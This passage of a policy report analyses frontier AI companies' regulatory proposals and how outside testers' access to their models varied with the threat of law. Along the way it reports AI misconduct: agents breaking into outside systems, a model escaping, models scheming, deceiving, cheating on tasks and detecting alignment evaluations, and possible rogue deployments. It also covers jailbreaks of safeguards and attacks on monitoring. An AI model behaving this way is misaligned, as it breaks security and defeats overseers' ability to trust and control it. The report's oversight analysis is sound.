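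Amodei compares the plan to the certification of aircraft and says the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail. Axios summarised this as a power to block releases "from Day 1". The framework is more cautious and offers legislators a range of options, including starting with a lighter approach. In the version it describes most fully, an agency could fine a developer for deploying a dangerous model, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Much of this would happen after release, whereas an airliner must be certified before it carries passengers.

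Google's plan leaves the most to be decided later. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, proposes an industry-funded regulator modelled on bodies such as FINRA, with federal oversight and some industry representatives on its board. Before releasing a significantly new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own safety framework. Auditors would check the developer's compliance with that framework once a year and report confidentially to the regulator. Tests of the models might also become compulsory once standards existed. The white paper says developers "could" hire these auditors. Walker (2026) calls the audits "independent, voluntary" in Google's summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

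Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that developers at first share models voluntarily with a FINRA-like body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough, so the voluntary stage has no fixed end.

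| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Google and Hassabis, June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Compulsory, by CAISI, once it has the capacity | Compulsory, by an independent evaluator, within six months of enactment | Voluntary at first, possibly compulsory later |
| Power to stop a release | None | Several options for legislators to choose from | Only once passing the tests is compulsory |
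| What the public sees | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | The evaluator's own review | The developer's framework, but not the audit reports |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law would displace them | They would stay unless the federal law was at least as strict as Anthropic's strongest proposals | Federal government should take the lead |

OpenAI asked for more in September, after its agents had broken into outside systems. Lehane, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists the details, including prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". If failing such an evaluation would block a model's release, OpenAI had dropped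 the objection it made three months earlier to any test that can stop a launch.

### Three readings of the requests

**The companies may believe that a law is needed.** The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, because it gave its reasons early and has mostly kept to them. In August 2024 it told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, once best practice was clearer. Less than two years later, after its Mythos model had shown how good AI had become at hacking, it asked for compulsory evaluation. It also wants evaluators to be free to embarrass it, which a company seeking only the appearance of oversight would avoid.

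It is harder to judge whether OpenAI believes in a law, since its position changed so much. Goryachev (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and cited the escape of its own unreleased model. The request is a reasonable response to new evidence, but a company might also make it to repair its reputation after an embarrassing incident, and The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

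**A law may suit these developers because it matches what they already do and costs their rivals more.** In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic complained that some companies had no safety protocol and others were vague about theirs, and said it wanted to spread its own attitude to safety "across the industry". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Fortune (2026) considered whether OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 was an attempt to build a regulatory moat.

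All three companies' plans exempt small developers, which weakens the usual form of this accusation. The burden would fall on other large developers and on start-ups about to join them. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier, and notes that OpenAI does not say where the threshold would be or who would pay. An established company could also influence the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with developers, and Google wants industry representatives on the board of the regulator it proposes.

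A company that wants to burden its rivals has a selfish reason to support a strict law, so evidence of selfishness does not by itself show that developers test their models to avoid one.

**These developers may accept a federal law in order to get state laws preempted.** This explanation fits OpenAI best. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI rules in return for voluntary federal access to its models, without proposing a national law to replace those rules. That August it asked California to treat a federal testing agreement as compliance. Its June 2026 blueprint offers much more, but would still preempt state laws on the same frontier risks.

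Suppose Congress passed OpenAI's plan in early 2027 and it displaced SB 53 at once, but CAISI took two years to hire staff and develop its tests. For those two years, developers would have neither California's duties nor a working federal evaluation. Khan identifies this gap as the plan's main danger and finds that OpenAI describes preemption in far more detail than the methods and institutions meant to replace state law. OpenAI says preemption should come with the comprehensive framework "in place", which could mean either enacted or working.

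Google called for federal preemption of state AI laws before it called for a regulator. In March 2025, it urged the White House to back federal legislation preventing "a patchwork of laws at the state level, especially for frontier AI development" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Anthropic's terms are nearly the opposite. It would allow preemption only by a federal regime at least as strict as the strongest measures it proposes, and only for the specific functions Congress had taken over. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. These conditions make it unlikely that Anthropic's aim is to avoid state regulation.

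### How the companies behaved when bills were on the table

David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team, was among the witnesses who warned a Senate committee in autumn 2024 that self-regulation was not enough. Miller reports that Harris thinks people should be sceptical when AI chief executives say they want regulation. Harris had helped California legislators write AI bills, and said he had learned how the industry works behind the scenes to weaken or kill bills it dislikes. His warning is a good reason to compare companies' endorsements of regulation with their conduct, though it does not show which endorsements were insincere.

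The Massachusetts bill is the most useful comparison because it would require outside evaluation. Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over the bill, according to The Information. OpenAI complained that the evaluations would be like taking an engine apart, which seems at odds with its call for mandatory federal testing a month earlier. One reason is that OpenAI objects to states doing the evaluations. Lehane wrote in July that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews" better left to federal experts with access to classified systems.

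This is a fair point about tests for biological weapons, but Massachusetts would use independent evaluators, not state officials, and OpenAI was not resisting a veto either. The remaining differences from OpenAI's own plan are that Massachusetts would require evaluations every 120 days and would not excuse a developer from them because of a federal backlog. OpenAI's opposition therefore somewhat supports the prediction that developers resist laws requiring tests they already allow, although a company could sincerely prefer one federal examiner to several state regimes.

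OpenAI's support for four California bills in September is weaker evidence of support for binding testing than its endorsement of the Illinois audits, which impose a recurring duty that it had not previously promised to accept. Lehane backed the California bills and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside assessors and auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. The other two concern young people and biological threats.

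Federal lobbying records show how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took. Accounts of particular meetings can reveal more. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides took an industry-funded trip to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that were lobbying to preempt state AI rules. The trip shows that Google sought preemption in private as well as in public, but not that anyone cited voluntary testing or that Google opposed a federal testing duty.

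The companies differ more clearly in their political donations. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, advocates a single national framework in place of state rules. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates who favour the industry.

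In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group co-founded by Brad Carson of ARI that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. In his June essay, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals. Spending heavily to elect candidates who would regulate the company seems inconsistent with trying to forestall regulation, although it would also make sense if the company expected the rules to hurt its competitors more.

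Brockman's donations are his own, and OpenAI has endorsed laws like the one Bores sponsored, so the donations are weak evidence of the company's policy. But a legislator who supports a state testing bill might reasonably pay more attention to a $100 million campaign fund than to OpenAI's blueprint.

### Why the hypothesis may fit one developer and not another

The same law costs some developers more than others. Anthropic had already written a safety policy and accepted outside testing, so SB 1047 would have added relatively little to its costs. Meta could have faced far higher costs from liability for modified versions of its openly released models, so it had more to gain by forestalling the bill. But Meta was not part of the US AISI agreements in August 2024, so it is a poor example of a company using testing to forestall regulation.

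OpenAI fits the hypothesis better than Anthropic, at least until August 2025. It cited voluntary commitments when it opposed SB 1047, and twice in 2025 it offered voluntary access in return for relief from state rules. These offers strongly support the claim that developers use voluntary testing to argue against binding rules. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to testing for that purpose, since it had already signed its testing agreement in 2024.

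By June 2026 OpenAI was now using its voluntary record to support a federal law. Its blueprint lists the White House commitments and CAISI's evaluations among the "building blocks" of such a law and says the world needs more than voluntary commitments. The threat of regulation had also grown, since three states had passed or were about to enact frontier safety laws and Mythos had alarmed Washington. A company that expects a law anyway does better to help write it than to insist that none is needed. OpenAI's recent requests therefore show that it no longer expects voluntary testing to be enough, but they reveal little about what it hoped for in 2024.

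Google's position is the most ambiguous because Hassabis proposes a voluntary stage first, which could postpone a testing law for as long as officials remain satisfied with it. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he hoped the new body would be operating before the end of the year and that the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed. Fortune (2026) called the plan "politically astute" because an administration that had ruled out licensing might accept a body that operated at arm's length from the government and began with voluntary tests.

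Within three days of the essay, the White House was reviewing a similar proposal developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. The voluntary stage may thus have been a concession to Trump's dislike of regulation rather than a way to avoid a law that Google feared. One way to tell is whether Google supports a fixed date for making the tests compulsory.

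## How testers' access changed as the threat of law fell and rose

Developers' letters and policy plans are evidence of what they wanted from legislators, and the access they gave testers is separate evidence of why they allowed testing. If avoiding law was one of their main reasons, access should have shrunk after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and Donald Trump took office in January 2025. It should have grown again in 2026, as Congress and several states considered compulsory testing.

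Testers' access only partly tracked the threat of law. Some testers had much less time with a major model in spring 2025, when the threat was low. But developers also began showing testers more of their models' reasoning and more internal data that year, and they went further in early 2026, before the threat in Washington rose again.

### Five measures of access

The simplest measure of access is how many days a tester has with a model before its release, but sources count the days differently. METR (2026) reported having ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), asked companies for the longest unbroken access that any outside tester had. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported more than two weeks but no more than three, so their other testers may have had less.

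Testing time is less useful if testers don't have the version that will be released. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so results from an early checkpoint may not apply to the final product. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had released the same version they used in their final safety evaluations. Google said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after those evaluations.

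Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to answer some questions. If a model refuses to discuss a virus, the tester learns that the safeguard works but not what information the model could provide without it. Other questions require the model's reasoning traces, or internal data such as records of misbehaviour by models that the company's own staff use. The last measure of access is whether testers can publish their findings without the company's approval.

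These measures can move in opposite directions, so a single score for access would hide how a change affects different testers. Suppose a developer gives testers 20 days with the public version of one model, then 10 days with a version of its successor that has no safeguards and shows its reasoning. A biologist looking for dangerous knowledge is probably better off with the 10 days, but a tester who needs weeks to set up long software tasks may be worse off.

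The regulatory threat is harder to measure because it depends on what developers expected, which none of them has published. The table uses bills, vetoes and elections as a rough substitute.

| Period | Threat of a costly law | Documented access |
|---|---|---|
| February to September 2024 | High: SB 1047 advanced in California, and Britain's new government planned a law | OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with US AISI; METR evaluated GPT-4o and o1-preview with OpenAI's cooperation |
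| October 2024 to January 2025 | Falling: Newsom's veto, Trump's election and the end of Biden's order | US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release |
| February to June 2025 | Low in Washington and London, though some states had audit bills | Some testers had less than a week with o3; Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report |
| July to December 2025 | Mixed: California and New York passed disclosure laws, while Trump tried to stop state regulation | METR read GPT-5's reasoning and an unredacted risk report by Anthropic |
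| January to March 2026 | Mixed: California's law was in force, but a federal testing law looked unlikely | Four developers gave METR their most capable internal models |
| April to August 2026 | Rising: alarm over Mythos, a federal order on voluntary testing and the Illinois audit law | CAISI signed three more developers; METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and began work inside Anthropic |
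| September to December 2026 | High: federal bills would let the government block releases | METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 and finished eleven weeks at Anthropic; UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 |

### Government tests after the veto

On 22 October 2024, three weeks after the veto, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that US AISI and UK AISI had tested together beforehand. The two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December. They examined both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. US AISI also attacked Claude's safeguards and reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past them in most cases.

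The tests fit the prediction poorly, because the companies gave access after the bill had died. But both companies had signed their agreements in August, and backing out within weeks would have looked bad. Joe Biden was also still president, so US AISI answered to an administration that wanted the tests.

### What companies disclosed by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 signatories, the seven original companies and nine that joined later. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers scored every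 company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average score was about 53%, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' ordinary practices already matched the commitments better. If so, the commitments may have described these companies' existing practices more than they changed them.

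Results for outside testing were more lopsided. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming that covered every risk named in the commitments. Because of their agreements with US AISI, they were also the only two to earn the point for sharing non-public information with government.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, for example, but a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. Likewise, a developer that let British officials test a model without announcing it would have earned nothing. The scoring can also overstate what a company did, since OpenAI's agreement with US AISI earned the same point whether the institute had a model for three weeks or three days.

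### Less time in spring 2025

The best evidence for the prediction comes from OpenAI, the company that scored highest. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days for safety tests that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation and other efficiencies had shortened the work. A few days later, METR wrote in its report on o3 that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time.

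The timing fits the explanation, because the threat of a law was low by then. But the threat was also very low during OpenAI's longest known period of testing, which undermines the explanation. OpenAI did that testing on GPT-4 in 2022 and early 2023, before any legislature was close to passing a law like SB 1047.

Competition explains both cases better. OpenAI had few close rivals when it tested GPT-4, but by early 2025 it was competing with several, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed American developers that January. The people who spoke to the Financial Times also blamed competitive pressure. The weak threat of a law may still have made it easier for OpenAI to give in to that pressure.

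Google faced a similar complaint after it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card reporting its safety tests. It published the card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring its commitments and had labelled the March version experimental.

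The dispute was mainly about what Google had disclosed, so it isn't evidence that Google gave testers less access than before. There was little access to cut in the United States, where, according to The Next Web, the government did not review Gemini before release until Google signed with CAISI in May 2026.

### More depth before the threat returned

While some testers were getting less time, others were seeing and publishing more. In May 2025 Anthropic published advice from Apollo Research not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived at high rates in Apollo's tests. Anthropic never released that version, and it said it had largely fixed the problem in the one it did release. It still published the embarrassing finding, though no American law required it to.

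That summer METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release and could read the model's reasoning. In October, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work or its customers', so METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had left out.

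In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its published evaluations and marks those done in partnership with a developer: three in 2024, six in 2025 and two in 2026. The number peaked in the year when a federal law was least likely. But these are publication dates, and some reports appeared months after the model's release. METR also spent more of its effort in 2026 examining whole companies, so the drop to two evaluations does not mean that it had less access.

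A defender of the prediction could answer that the threat of law had begun to rise again in 2025. In June, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual third-party audits. In July the Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI, and in September California passed SB 53. Developers might have given testers more access because of the threat of state laws, even though the federal government was hostile to regulation.

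The most ambitious project of the period ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make one hard to shut down.

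None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, which gave METR more editorial freedom than earlier arrangements had. But each company could redact its private information, and could withdraw silently before approving its use. METR wrote that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgment.

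The companies agreed to all this before Anthropic announced Mythos in April and before the White House drafted its order on testing. The disclosure laws that California and New York had already passed did not require it. Nobody has produced evidence that any of the four took part because they foresaw the political alarm that followed. Developers might have foreseen it, since they knew what their unreleased models could do, and Anthropic in particular may have expected Mythos to frighten officials.

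### What changed in 2026

Government testing expanded as the threat rose, with three new CAISI agreements in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but that total is of limited use for testing the prediction because CAISI did not say how many it had done each year. The total may also include evaluations of openly released models such as DeepSeek's, which CAISI can test without anyone's permission.

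Developers also had reasons to cooperate that were unrelated to a new statute. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended under an export-control directive within days of its release in June. A company that wanted to avoid such an order would have had good reason to show officials its next model early.

A better test is to compare the access that testers in two countries had to the same model. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, three weeks after the British government again left an AI bill out of its legislative plans. The only outside tester it listed for Claude Opus 4.7 was UK AISI, which had received unreleased checkpoints and could read the model's full reasoning. Both governments tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring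 system and the reasoning of the monitoring models.

On this evidence, developers gave Britain deep access when a testing law there seemed unlikely. That counts against the threat of law as the main explanation and suggests that UK AISI's skill at attacking safeguards mattered more. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI does some of its work in classified settings and may have had undisclosed access.

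OpenAI's terms for publishing METR's evaluations changed little between November 2025 and June 2026, although the threat of law rose. In November, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The same terms applied when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

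METR had deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the raw reasoning, but it could not measure the model reliably because the model cheated so often. If METR counted cheating as failure, the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 11 hours. If it counted cheating as success, that task length rose to more than 270 hours. METR judged the model's abilities partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

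METR also explained that more time with a model before release would not be enough. A model that misbehaves less may have become safer or may have learned to hide its misbehaviour, and testers need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which. Developers may therefore have given more internal access in 2026 because testers had started to ask for it.

Testers did not get more days with models as the threat of law rose. In September 2026, while senators were negotiating over a power to block unsafe models, METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. That was about half the time it had with GPT-5 a year earlier, though the models came from different companies. METR ran five tasks, took no payment and drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit.

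Anthropic then reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development, and cited external testing as consistent with this conclusion. METR, however, had specified that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. A legislator who read only Anthropic's summary could easily have taken more reassurance from the test than METR had offered.

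Developers weakened other voluntary practices as the threat of law rose. The Future of Life Institute found that, by June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. A developer trying to persuade legislators that self-regulation works would have had reason to keep those pledges at least until the bills failed.

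The White House caused UK AISI's 17-day loss of access in September 2026, so the episode provides little evidence about developers' motives. The institute then resumed its pre-release tests. In December it reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much closer access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

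METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

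METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is plausible, since rivals could learn a lot from data on how AI speeds up research. But the public has to trust METR that the redactions did not also hide something embarrassing.

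The agreement did protect METR's freedom to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. A tester that needs the company's approval for its whole report may not be able to tell readers even about the redactions.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts, which differed in ways that no test of a finished model could have revealed. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied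 a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Political pressure probably contributed to this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It cited Anthropic's September pledge to accept stronger outside assessment and the White House accord the company signed that month. But METR's work at Anthropic had begun in August, so neither promise can have started it, though they may have widened it.

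Anthropic had also accepted unwelcome scrutiny before the autumn. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. By March, a METR employee had already spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, according to METR's list of its work. OpenAI allowed a similar exercise later, and METR published the results in October. OpenAI's exercise fits the prediction better than Anthropic's because it came after the threat in Washington rose.

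### Other causes, and too few cases

Testers' capacity grew along with their access. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to carry out risk assessments. Funding matters because a small group cannot put staff inside a company for eleven weeks, even if the company is willing. Government testers also had limits, as The Next Web reported that CAISI had fewer than 200 staff and that the White House had pushed out a new director after four days.

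Security concerns can limit testers' access regardless of legislation, because a stolen model without safeguards would be dangerous. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Anthropic still went ahead with METR's assessment, so the incidents do not seem to have reduced METR's access to Anthropic's models.

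The effect of AI agent incidents on testers' access is harder to separate from the effect of the threat of law, because the incidents also affected that threat. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, senators wanted new rules, and METR's president testified to them about the incident. The break-in also gave developers an engineering reason to let outsiders examine their monitoring.

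Some of the apparent growth in testers' access in 2026 may reflect greater disclosure, because California began requiring large developers that January to report whether they had used outside testers. Growth in access to reasoning traces is also hard to interpret, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model only in September 2024 and testers could not have asked for traces much earlier.

Even if testers' access had risen and fallen exactly with the threat of law, that would be weak evidence that companies granted it to forestall regulation. The record can be divided into three phases, with the threat high in 2024, low in 2025 and high in 2026. If access had varied at random, it would still have been lowest in the middle phase one time in three. Dividing the record more finely adds few independent observations, because the same few companies and testers appear in most of them and each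 arrangement built on the last. A mismatch would not refute forestalling either, because Lyon and Maxwell's model allows voluntary action to increase as the threat falls.

A proper test of whether access changed with the threat of law would need records of when each tester received each model, which version it was, what the tester could see and what the developer let the tester publish. Developers have these records, but California's legislators cut the clause of SB 53 that would have required developers to publish some of this information.
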